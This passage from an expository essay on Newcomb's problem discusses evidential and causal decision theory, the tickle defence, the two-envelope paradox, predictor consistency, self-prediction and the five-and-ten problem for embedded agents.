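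That difference is causal, and a joint distribution does not always contain it. Critics of EDT say that someone who follows the theory is not allowed to use anything beyond the joint distribution.

### The treatment that seems to kill

An online dispute about this objection turned on HAART, a combination drug therapy for HIV. Doctors give it mainly to patients who are already very ill, so the treated patients may die more often even if the drugs help everyone. These figures illustrate the problem:

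| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 450 | 180 | 50 | 30 |
| Mildly ill | 50 | 3 | 450 | 45 |
| Everyone | 500 | 183 | 500 | 75 |

Treatment lowers the death rate from 60 to 40 per cent among the severely ill, and from 10 to 6 per cent among the mildly ill. Yet 36.6 per cent of all treated patients die, compared with 15 per cent of the untreated, so a doctor who conditioned only on whether patients were treated would withhold drugs that work.

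No sensible evidentialist would do that. The doctor can see how ill her patient is, so she should compare the death rates within that patient's row. As with the urge, the extra observation screens off her decision from the misleading factor.

The critics made the example harder by having two rounds of treatment with a blood test in between. Researchers assign the first round at random, and the second depends on the test result. The result reflects both the first round and the patient's underlying health, which affects survival but isn't observed directly. Ignoring the test mixes healthier patients with sicker ones. But holding the test result fixed while assessing the first round is also a mistake, because part of that round's benefit may come from improving whatever the test measures. Holding the result fixed can also create a false correlation between the first round and the patient's underlying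 health.

The correct procedure, for a patient who receives both rounds, is to find the death rate for each test result and weight it by how often that result follows the first treatment:

P(death) = Σ P(result | first round) × P(death | first round, result, second round)

The sum runs over the possible results. A defender of EDT replied that a doctor using ordinary conditional probabilities will reach the same recommendations if she treats the two decisions separately. When she makes the first decision, she has no result to condition on, though she must predict what she will do once she has one. When she makes the second, she conditions on the result, which is the only factor relevant to survival that influenced who received the second treatment. In both decisions, the probability of death given her act equals the probability of death if she brings the act about.

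The critics replied that she can recognise this only by knowing which factors influenced which. They concluded that an evidentialist who gets the right answer is already using CDT.

The doctor cannot tell from the table of past cases which conditional probabilities apply to her patient, so she does need causal knowledge. But EDT is a rule for weighting outcomes, and someone who follows it can still hold causal beliefs and use them as evidence. Vassend objects that the difference between the theories vanishes if there are no limits on how each side may justify its probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, though, EDT and CDT still recommend different acts if the forecast and the choice remain correlated after the chooser has used all her causal knowledge.

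### When the best thing to do is nothing

Vassend offers an example with no plausible confounder to hold fixed. You have a computer that works most of the time but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because tampering with it will make it less likely to work and leaving it alone will not change its chances.

Vassend argues that an evidential decision theorist cannot accept both reasons. For them, the first means that the computer's probability of working given that you leave it alone equals its unconditional probability of working. The second means that the probability is lower given any kind of tampering. But the unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones. If one of them equals the average and all the others are below it, the others must have zero weight. Both reasons can therefore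 hold only if the probability that you leave the computer alone is 1. Vassend assumes only that your other beliefs are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to your own acts, not that you actually make one.

Suppose the computer works with probability 0.9 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you tamper with it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that you will leave it alone, the overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Learning that you will do nothing raises this to 0.9, which makes doing nothing seem to help. In Vassend's causal model, doing nothing leaves the system's original distribution unchanged, so the two reasons can both be true.

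With these numbers EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5. Vassend mainly objects that EDT cannot reproduce the reasoning, which matters when people have no precise probabilities and must rely on the two general claims. An evidentialist could reply that "how likely it is to work" already means how likely it is to work if nobody touches it, so the comparison is between leaving it alone and tampering with it. The example therefore shows that holding confounders fixed does not turn evidential reasoning into causal reasoning, but it does not show EDT recommending the wrong act.

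### Can a tickle settle Newcomb's problem?

Eells thought the defence also worked for Newcomb's Problem, and that EDT therefore does not recommend one-boxing. The earlier example of cautious and bold choosers shows how he could be right. A chooser who knows she is cautious has a 0.9 chance of the million whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If she knows she is bold, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. In either case, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

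But EDT favours two-boxing only if she is at least about 99.986 per cent sure of her temperament. If she is 99 per cent sure that she is cautious, the probability of the million is 0.899 if she takes one box and 0.833 if she takes two, so the expected payoff from one-boxing is still about $65,000 higher. In the smoking example, a remaining difference of up to 0.1 in the chance of cancer did not change EDT's recommendation, but here a difference of more than 0.001 in the probability of the million is enough to make EDT favour one-boxing.

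The defence can also fail, depending on how Newcomb's story is specified. Neal stipulates that, given her choice, nothing the chooser knows about herself changes the predictor's accuracy. If r is 0.82, it must be 0.82 both for a chooser who knows she is cautious and for one who knows she is bold. The simple model of temperament violates this condition, so a predictor that meets it must be responding to something the chooser cannot detect in herself. No feeling or inclination she notices will then screen off her choice from the forecast, and EDT recommends one-boxing after all.

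Jeffrey once proposed including a different kind of self-knowledge, the reasoner's knowledge of her own decision. She might decide to take one box and still end up taking both. Suppose that the predictor forecasts decisions with 90 per cent accuracy and takes no account of such slips. If she has decided to take one box, the million is there with probability 0.9 whether she then takes one box or both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both is also worth $1,000 more if she has decided to take both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, meaning the only one that still has the highest expected value once she has decided on it. Jeffrey later reported that this criterion broke down in certain other cases.

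In his later treatment of the boxes, he compares the choice and the forecast to two independent draws from an urn containing tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. If every proportion is equally likely, the forecast matches the choice with probability 2/3, and one-boxing is worth about $667,000 against $334,000 for two-boxing. As the chooser becomes more confident about the contents of the urn, she learns less about the other draw from her own choice. When she is 99.9 per cent sure that she will take both boxes, each choice is worth $2,000, and if she is any surer, two-boxing is better.

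In the urn model, the conditional probabilities drift as she deliberates, just as the smoker's did. A fixed r passes Jeffrey's test, which would mean she treats her choice as promoting a forecast that already exists. Jeffrey finds it hard to believe that anyone's probabilities could behave like this in such a case. But one could instead conclude that, if the story can include both a fixed r and a forecast that the choice cannot influence, constant conditional probabilities are not a reliable sign of causation.

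Isaacs and Levinstein consider it unclear whether the tickle defence works for Newcomb's problem, and they offer a case they think it cannot handle. John's captors have tossed a coin and will release him if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He forgets each round after it ends. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

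Imagine 200 such prisoners, half with heads and half with tails. If none of them pays, there are 180 red flashes after tails and 20 after heads, so a red flash means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If they all pay, there are 189 after tails and 29 after heads, and the chance falls to about 86.7 per cent. Paying is slightly better news, so EDT tells John to pay, although the coin has already landed and payers suffer torture as often as non-payers. (Counting every flash equally is controversial when two flashes might look the same. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the difficulty by varying the brightness of the light between rounds, and they get the same percentages.)

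No urge can screen off John's choice here, because he is certain only that his choices match, not that they follow his inclinations. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring a choice to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's advice. They are sceptical of this requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, as it did for the buyer offered two boxes at $1 each.

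## Which paradoxical set-ups contradict themselves?

Some readers who wrote to Gardner's column rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. One can check such a complaint by looking for a joint distribution that satisfies all of the story's stipulations. Finding one shows that the stipulations are consistent, and proving that none exists shows that they contradict each other.

A probability distribution over choices and forecasts does not show how anyone could make such forecasts, or whether the choice influences them. A story that passes the test may therefore still be physically impossible. If a story fails, no distribution fits it, so there are no probabilities to calculate with.

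### Two envelopes

The test finds the mistake in the two-envelope paradox. Someone puts money into two envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other. You pick one at random and may then swap it for the other. Call the amount in your envelope A. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2A or A/2, so its expected content is

1/2 × 2A + 1/2 × A/2 = 1.25A

Since you picked at random, you have no reason to prefer either envelope. Yet swapping seems to bring an average gain of 25 per cent, and by the same reasoning you should then swap back. The Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published a version with neckties in 1943. Gardner, who popularised a version with wallets, admitted that he could show why swapping brings no advantage but could not say exactly what was wrong with the argument for it.

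To test the assumption that the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much, suppose that the pair of envelopes holds $1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8, and that each pair has probability 1/3.

| You hold | Probability | The other envelope | Average gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2 | +$1.00 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $1 or $4, equally likely | +$0.50 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $2 or $8, equally likely | +$1.00 |
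| $8 | 1/6 | $4 | −$4.00 |

If you always swap, your average gain is 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 − 1/6 × 4 = 0. You have an even chance of doubling or halving your money only if you hold one of the two middle amounts. Five times out of six, you hold an amount for which the expected gain from swapping is positive, but the loss from swapping $8 cancels those gains on average.

Adding more pairs only moves the ends. For the even chance to hold at $8, the pair ($8, $16) must be as probable as ($4, $8). The same reasoning applies to every amount as the chain continues up through $16 and down through 50 cents, so every pair in an endless chain would need the same probability. The probabilities would then sum to infinity if each were above zero, or to zero if each were zero. Since they must sum to 1, no joint distribution makes double and half equally likely for every amount. *Anna Karenina and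 The Two Envelopes Problem* (2020) explains that the step that assigns the even chances and the step that averages over them cannot both be right if the amounts have a proper distribution, meaning one whose probabilities sum to 1.

Someone who knows nothing about the amounts might prefer to spread the probability evenly up to some cap. *The two envelopes probability paradox* (2012) analyses this case, assuming that the smaller amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and L. The other envelope is still not equally likely to hold double or half. The larger amount is spread over a range twice as wide, so any given amount below L is the smaller of the two with probability 2/3. Swapping it brings an average gain of 50 per cent, which is more than in the original argument. An amount above L must be the larger one, so swapping it loses half. Weighted by probability, the gains below L and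 the losses above it are both 3L/16, so they cancel.

The original calculation is correct for a different set-up, which the economist Barry Nalebuff described in 1988. Someone first puts money into your envelope and then tosses a coin to decide whether the other will hold twice as much or half as much. The coin makes double and half equally likely whatever amount is in your envelope. The two envelopes are no longer interchangeable, and you should swap.

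### An average that does not exist

An argument can pass the test and still fail. The philosopher John Broome discussed a proper distribution that makes swapping look good whatever amount is in your envelope. The smaller envelope holds 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, where n = 0, 1, 2, .... The probabilities begin 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, with each two thirds of the one before, and they sum to 1.

Suppose you find $2. The probability of drawing it from the pair ($1, $2) is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the probability of drawing it from ($2, $4) is 1/2 × 2/9 = 1/9. Dividing each by their total gives 3/5 and 2/5, so the other envelope holds 3/5 × $1 + 2/5 × $4 = $2.20 on average. The same 3/5 and 2/5 apply to every larger amount, so the other envelope holds on average 1.1 times what you found. If you find $1, the other envelope must hold $2. You would therefore swap whatever you found, so apparently you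 should swap without looking.

The average gain from swapping depends on the order in which you add up the cases. If you group them by the amount you hold, the terms are 1/6, 1/18, 2/27 and so on. After the second term, each is a third larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. If you group them by pair, every pair contributes zero, because you are as likely to gain the smaller amount as to lose it. The average gain is therefore undefined. This can happen only because each envelope has an infinite mean. *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* points out that every example of this kind has one, and that anyone who opens such an envelope will be disappointed, because any actual sum is less than the infinite mean.

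Capping the amounts, even at an absurdly high level, restores the ordinary answer that swapping gains nothing on average. Suppose the smaller amount cannot exceed 2⁴⁵ dollars, about $35 trillion. A million draws from Broome's distribution would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including a larger one. Swapping still has a positive expected gain at every amount except the largest, and these gains average about $70,000 a game. But about once in 500 million games you hold the largest amount and lose $35 trillion by swapping, which exactly cancels the gains on average.

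Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel thought it too easy to blame the paradox on infinite means, since people can sensibly prefer one gamble to another when both have infinite means. For example, an envelope that always held a dollar more than its neighbour would be better even if both means were infinite. But Broome's case shows that "better at every amount" does not always imply "better overall". The two-boxer makes the same kind of inference when she appeals to a friend who has seen inside the opaque box, but her payoffs are finite, so an opponent has to find some other fault with her argument.

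### A predictor that is never wrong

Raising the accuracy r to 1 in Newcomb's problem gives this table, where c is again the probability that the chooser takes one box:

| | F1 (one box forecast) | F2 (two boxes forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (takes one box) | c | 0 |
| C2 (takes two boxes) | 0 | 1 − c |

No cell is negative and the four sum to 1, so perfect accuracy alone creates no contradiction. The results also change gradually as r approaches 1. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) compares a perfect predictor with one that is right 80 per cent of the time, using boxes of $10 and $1. With the imperfect predictor, the cells are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. One-boxing is then worth $8 on average instead of $10, and two-boxing $3 instead of $1.

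A predictor that is never in fact wrong differs from one that could not be wrong whatever the chooser did. Suppose the box is full and she is about to take only that box. If the predictor could not be wrong, the box would have been empty had she taken both. But if her choice makes no difference to the contents, the box would still have been full. These two conclusions cannot both be true if she could have taken both boxes. Anyone who insists on an infallible predictor must therefore accept that the contents depend on her choice or deny that she has two options. The table requires neither, because it only sets the frequency of wrong forecasts at zero and does not specify what would have happened if she had acted differently.

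If the predictor is perfectly accurate, the two-boxer's well-informed friend can infer from seeing a full box that the chooser will take only that box, so her advice to take both is certain to be ignored. Nozick's original predictor was only almost certain to be right, so there was some chance the chooser would follow the advice.

### Tossing a coin

People who suspect a contradiction often imagine a chooser who lets a fair coin decide. Suppose that the coin is independent of the forecast, and let f be the probability that the predictor forecasts one box. The forecast is right with probability

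1/2 × f + 1/2 × (1 − f) = 1/2

whatever f is. No joint distribution therefore combines a fair, independent coin with a value of r above 1/2, which is the same obstacle that kept Fearful's and Realist's games apart.

This refutes a story in which everybody tosses coins and the predictor is usually right, but Newcomb's story does not require anybody to toss a coin. If a share t of choosers toss coins, and the predictor is right about half of them and all of the others, its success rate is 1 − t/2. A 95 per cent success rate is therefore compatible with one chooser in ten tossing a coin.

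The objection has more force against a predictor who would be right about any chooser, however she decided. Such a predictor would also have to foresee the coin toss, so the toss would not be independent of the forecast. Nozick's extra rule avoids this by adding a third forecast, "she will decide at random", which can be perfectly accurate. That forecast leaves the opaque box empty, so a chooser who tosses a fair coin gets $500 on average. Another repair is to fill the box in proportion to the chance that she takes it alone. If that chance is q, she can expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Both repairs make the predictor forecast how she will decide instead of the act that results.

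### Two transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the chooser can see whether the million is there before she acts, so a complete policy has to specify what she will do in each case. There are four such policies. With a perfect predictor, the larger box is full exactly when she goes on to take it alone, and one can check each policy against each way of filling it:

| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Fillings compatible with a perfect predictor | Payoff |
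|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Full only | $1,000,000 |
| Takes two | Takes two | Empty only | $1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes two | Full or empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Takes two | Takes one | None | None |

In the third row, the predictor would be right whether it filled the box or left it empty, so its perfection does not determine which it does. Similarly, "This sentence is true" can be called true or false without contradiction. The fourth row describes a contrarian. If the box is full, she takes both boxes, so it should have been empty. If it is empty, she takes only that box, so it should have been full. No joint distribution is consistent with both this chooser and a perfect predictor.

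Lowering the required accuracy a little does not remove the contradiction. The contrarian does the opposite of every forecast, so every forecast about her is wrong. If a share k of the population are contrarians, no predictor can be right about more than 1 − k of the population.

All four policies become consistent if the predictor instead forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing the box full, and fills it exactly when she would take only that box. The first and third policies then bring $1,000,000, and the second brings $1,000. The contrarian would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves it out, and she takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

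In Newcomb's original story, the box is opaque, so the chooser cannot follow either of the last two policies, which depend on seeing what is inside. Each policy she can follow is compatible with only one way of filling the box.

### Must every predictor fail at something?

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general theorem that resembles the contrarian's trick. As he and Benford describe it, any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task.

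*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) defines an inference device as having a set-up, which covers how someone prepares the device and what they ask it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees that the conclusion is "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value. To infer the opposite of its own conclusion, a device would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concluded "no". This is impossible, so every device has at least one quantity it cannot infer.

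Wolpert (2007) emphasises in *Physical limits of inference* that the result does not depend on the laws of physics. He likens it to the halting theorem, which rules out a computer program that can work out, for any program, whether that program will ever stop. He had already proved, in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, that no computer can correctly predict the future of every physical system outside it before that future arrives.

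But the theorem does not rule out Newcomb's predictor, which has to succeed at only one task. Wolpert and Benford say that it does not resolve the paradox. The predictor must fail when a contrarian faces transparent boxes, because she can see what it forecast and do the opposite. An opaque box prevents this by hiding the forecast from her.

### The comparison with the liar

Some philosophers think that Newcomb's story is as defective as the contrarian's. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) calls this the "no box" view because its supporters hold that neither choice is right. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess tries to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against several of them. Since the perfect-predictor table passes the consistency test, any contradiction these philosophers find must come from a premise missing from the table.

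Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares the problem with the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He describes the chooser's position with two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second statement into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which no act can satisfy. The joint distribution shows the same contradiction. The first statement sets the probabilities of the two cells for correct forecasts to zero, and the second sets the other two to zero, so the four probabilities cannot sum to 1.

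The contradiction is real, but the first statement is Slezak's addition. It requires the chooser to do the opposite of the forecast every time, which she cannot do reliably without seeing it. Slezak adds it because he thinks that a chooser who hopes to commit herself to one box and then take both is trying to outwit the predictor, and that this amounts to trying to escape from herself. A chooser may well wish for a wrong forecast, since that is the only way to get $1,001,000, but wishing for one does not make her always choose the opposite of the forecast.

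Slezak also objects to the common-cause reading, in which the predictor examines an earlier state that influences the choice. In his view, the only relevant brain state is the one that constitutes the decision. Because that state comes after the forecast, it could affect the forecast only by backward causation. If the predictor examined an earlier state instead, the chooser could still depart from it. This objection adds a second premise, that the predictor must respond to the decision itself. But Slezak's own demon is right 95 per cent of the time, which requires only an earlier state from which the decision departs 5 per cent of the time.

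He suggests a laboratory version that would use such a state. Scalp electrodes can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use this signal to fill the box or leave it empty. If the apparatus worked, its record would provide a joint distribution. The set-up would not quite be Newcomb's problem, because the chooser would not have the time Neal requires to deliberate after the computer had acted.

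### A description without end

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, claim that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it. They argue that the chooser must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take, because otherwise she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. The forecast is about how many she will take in particular circumstances, namely those in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. That description repeats the phrase "how many boxes she will take", so the circumstances must be specified again, and so on without end.

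One could stop the regress by saying that the predictor forecast that the chooser would take both boxes, but the chooser would then believe that the opaque box is empty, and taking both would be trivially right. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description of the set-up would be infinitely long, so no human can grasp it.

They assume that we can understand the circumstances only if we can spell them out without referring back to them. That is a strict requirement. We can identify a choice as the one a certain person will make at a certain table at noon, and a forecast can be about that choice whatever she believes. An endless expansion doesn't always prevent understanding either. In the equation x = 1 + x/2, we can replace the x on the right with 1 + x/2 as often as we like, but the solution is still x = 2.

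Maitzen and Wilson consider the objection that the problem needs only conditional probabilities, with no mention of prediction. They reply that the regress returns. The probability of getting the million given one-boxing is undefined unless one-boxing has some chance. A rational chooser gives one-boxing no chance unless she already accepts that this conditional probability is high, and she can accept that only if one-boxing has some chance.

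This is circular, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction. The even table contains both a 0.5 probability of one-boxing and an accuracy of 0.9. A chooser who rejects both beliefs is also consistent, so her position resembles the third policy for transparent boxes, which has two compatible fillings. A joint distribution doesn't require her to establish one belief before the other, although Maitzen and Wilson assume that she must.

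They accept a similar conclusion about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not about the repeated game, because a player there can begin by cooperating without any view about what the other will do. Their conclusion about the one-shot game makes their standard of understanding look too high, since we can state that game just by giving the payoffs and saying that neither player sees the other's move.

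Maitzen and Wilson also mention the liar sentence, which they say looks comprehensible but arguably expresses nothing. Slezak thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson from it. He argues that the sentence is paradoxical because we understand it perfectly well and find that it seems both true and false. He seems to be right, since nobody could derive a contradiction from a meaningless sentence.

### Escher's staircase

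In a 2004 remark quoted by Slezak, Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, "on which an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started". The staircase fails a consistency test because no set of heights can make each step higher than the one before and the first step higher than the last. Every part of the drawing looks fine, and one sees the impossibility only by following the stairs all the way round.

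The four combinations of choice and forecast in Newcomb's problem can be given consistent probabilities, so comparing it to a contradictory set-up requires a further premise, which Jeffrey's rigidity test supplies. According to the test, a chooser who holds the predictor's accuracy fixed treats her choice as helping to bring about a forecast that has already been made. Someone who rejects the test can accept without contradiction that the accuracy is fixed and that the forecast came before the choice.

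### Could such a predictor exist?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie looked for the fault in the predictor's success. According to Maitzen and Wilson, he argued that any conceivable explanation of this success makes the problem incoherent. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, also cut the million to $10,000, because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. (That raises the break-even accuracy to 0.55.)

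We can test his claim against possible explanations of the predictor's success. If the predictor has merely been lucky, the chooser has no reason to expect it to be right again, and she should take both boxes. If it changes the contents through a trapdoor after she has chosen, or if her choice somehow causes the earlier forecast, the contents are not fixed and she should take only one box. None of these is the problem as Nozick intended it. But if the predictor has detected a trait that influences her choice, as in the example of cautious and bold choosers, the contents are fixed and the forecast is still reliable.

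To exclude this last case, Mackie would have to assume that a choice influenced by a detectable trait is not a real choice. In that example, one in ten cautious people takes both boxes, so the trait does not determine what anyone does. The assumption is more plausible for a trait that fully determines the choice, but Newcomb's problem does not require such a trait.

Mackie concluded that the situation "simply cannot occur". *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post that quotes this with approval, advises anyone who believes she is facing the problem to revise her beliefs until she no longer does. The post relies partly on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who requires that the chooser herself be able to see the conflict between EDT and CDT. To see it, she must know her own probabilities and utilities, and know that she maximises expected utility. Bermúdez argues that someone who knows this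 much about herself already has any evidence that her act could give her, so the tickle defence always applies and the two theories never really disagree.

Requiring complete self-knowledge adds a lot to the story. A chooser can do both calculations and see what each theory recommends without knowing which recommendation she will follow. Bermúdez's requirement also conflicts with Neal's version, in which nothing she knows about herself changes the predictor's accuracy given her choice.

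Neal tries to show with a concrete example that a real person could believe in an accuracy of this kind. His predictor sorts participants into categories and is right with probability 0.7, well above the break-even point. He shows that a participant who knows her own categories will still accept 0.7 as the accuracy in her own case if and only if her initial beliefs satisfy certain symmetry conditions. So a set-up that includes the chooser's beliefs can be consistent, provided she starts with suitable ones.

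J. H. Schmidt defended the problem against Mackie and other sceptics in 1998 with a story about dwarfs smaller than particles, whose science is millennia ahead of ours. Slezak questions the story's plausibility and adds that it produces only the impression of backward causation.

### Dilemmas of rationality

One can also accept the story and conclude that the requirements of rationality conflict. In *Rational Dilemmas* (2002), Graham Priest argued that "you ought to choose one box, and that you ought to choose both boxes". He regards the argument for each choice as valid, so whatever the chooser does, she fails to do something that rationality requires.

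Priest's dilemma does not conflict with the joint distribution, which contains no statement about what anyone ought to do. The dilemma also requires the premise that a rational person must obey both the principle behind one-boxing and the principle behind two-boxing. Followers of EDT and CDT each accept one of these principles for this case and reject the other, so neither side faces the dilemma. Priest can reply, correctly, that both principles are deeply plausible and that decades of argument have dislodged neither. But we would also expect a long disagreement if one side were wrong and unpersuaded.

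A game without a predictor comes closer to a real contradiction. Haim Gaifman published it in 1983 and Robert Koons discussed it in 1992. Adam is about to play checkers for a stake of $100. His opponent promises him a bonus of $1,000 if he behaves irrationally during the game. If Adam deliberately plays to lose, he gives up $100 to gain $1,000, which seems rational, so he earns no bonus. If he plays to win instead, he seems to be giving up the bonus, which is irrational, so he earns it.

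Suppose that a way of playing counts as irrational exactly when it pays less than the alternative, bonus included. There are four ways to apply the label:

| Counts as irrational | Playing to win pays | Playing to lose pays | Pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing to lose | $100 | $1,000 | Playing to win |
| Playing to win | $1,100 | $0 | Playing to lose |
| Both | $1,100 | $1,000 | Playing to lose |
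| Neither | $100 | $0 | Playing to lose |

The first and last columns disagree in every row, so the promise contradicts itself under this definition. Lewis's predictor, who tried to reward whatever EDT counted as irrational, failed for the same reason. If the opponent instead promised the bonus for moves that were obviously bad by the rules of checkers alone, Adam could play to lose and end up with $900 more than he would have won.

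Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, connects this puzzle with the liar paradox and proposes an "acyclicity principle" to keep such circles out of rational choice. He presents the principle as part of the logic of being an agent and finds it strongly appealing in its own right, so the contradictions only help to confirm it. Newcomb's problem does not contain this circle, because the million depends on which act the predictor expected, and one can tell whether the chooser performed that act without first deciding whether it was rational.

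## How can an agent evaluate an act it is certain not to perform?

A joint distribution can be consistent and still leave an act without a value. To value one-boxing, the evidential calculation needs

P(F1|C1) = P(F1 and C1) / P(C1).

If the chooser is certain that she will take both boxes, then P(C1), the probability that she takes only one, is zero. P(F1 and C1) cannot be larger than P(C1), so it is zero too, and the conditional probability P(F1 | C1) = P(F1 and C1)/P(C1) becomes 0/0, which is undefined. If P(C1) is above zero, however small, the fraction equals the predictor's accuracy.

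People are seldom certain what they will do, but a deterministic agent that knows its own decision rule may be able to work out its choice, and then every act it rejects has probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as one of several difficulties for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and compare the results of different presses. An agent inside its environment has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the environment and it only ever makes one choice.

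EDT could ignore acts with probability zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares define it that way in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An evidentialist who is certain that she will take one box then has nothing to compare it with, so she takes one box, and likewise she takes two if she is certain that she will take two. Either belief is self-fulfilling, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that such extreme beliefs can make a follower of EDT do anything.

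Under CDT, an agent can calculate the expected value of an act it is certain not to perform, because Lewis's formula uses the unconditional probabilities of the dependency hypotheses. A chooser who is certain to take both boxes can still calculate that taking one would bring her $1,000 less. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, considers the problem of conditioning on the impossible an important argument for CDT that he had omitted from an earlier post defending EDT. But to use Lewis's formula, the agent must already know what would happen if it did something else. That is hard to say for a deterministic agent, because doing something else would contradict its own decision rule.

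### Levi's ban on self-prediction

Levi would not let the chooser assign a probability to C1 at all. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among options must regard each of them as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she should not assign her options any probabilities, not even moderate ones such as 0.7.

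He argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B, and somebody offers to sell her a bet that pays $100 if she does A. Because the choice is still hers, she can buy the bet at any price below $100 and make a profit by doing A. Her fair price is therefore $100. If fair prices measure probabilities, she is certain that she will do A. B is then not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it was never one of her options. The same reasoning removes every option except the best ones, so a theory of rational choice would have no options left to rule out.

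The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that an agent's willingness to accept the bet together with doing A does not show what she would pay for the bet on its own. If she had any doubt that she would do A, she might be unwilling to pay as much. Levi replies that accepting the bet and doing A is a single option under her control, so she has no reason to doubt that she would do A.

This reply defends the price of $100, but it also suggests that the price does not measure a belief. A jockey who can lose a race whenever he likes might pay nearly the full stake for a bet against himself, even if he had no prior opinion about whether he would lose. Levi acknowledges that his argument depends on equating fair prices with probabilities. Anyone who rejects that equation for acts under her own control can still assign probabilities to those acts. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts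 many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis, including those based on betting, and suggests several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own acts.

If Levi is right, the chooser has no joint distribution over choice and forecast, because every cell of the table depends on the probability that she takes one box. She could still calculate expected payoffs by treating P(F1|C1) = 0.9 as a basic belief instead of a ratio of two other probabilities. That gives the usual $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, and avoids dividing by zero. It also fits Levi's distinction between having probability zero and being impossible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever has probability 1 of landing heads half the time in the long run, but is not absolutely certain to.

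The drawback of treating P(F1|C1) as a basic belief is that the probability axioms no longer restrict it when P(C1) is zero. They require P(F1 and C1) to equal P(F1|C1) × P(C1), which becomes 0 = P(F1|C1) × 0 and holds for any value of P(F1|C1). So the agent needs some other reason to set P(F1|C1) to 0.9 instead of 0.1. In Newcomb's story the predictor's record provides one, but an agent that has to derive the consequences of its acts from its own code may get them badly wrong.

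### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it takes the $5 because it has reasoned correctly about itself.

The agent is a program that can refer to its own code and to the code of its environment. The environment pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 and $5 if it takes the $5. Before choosing, the agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

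One would expect the search to fail. But in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, because anything follows from a contradiction. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, I will find it.
2. Because 5 is greater than 0, I will then take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S is true.
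3. I will not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

This does not yet show that S has a proof. The missing step is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can prove the fourth line by examining its own code, so it can prove S. It then finds that proof and takes the $5.

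S is true in the logician's sense, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is the wrong answer to the question the agent needed to ask, which is what it would get if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the argument a "spurious proof". Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong precisely when it has enough time to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what it would get by taking it.

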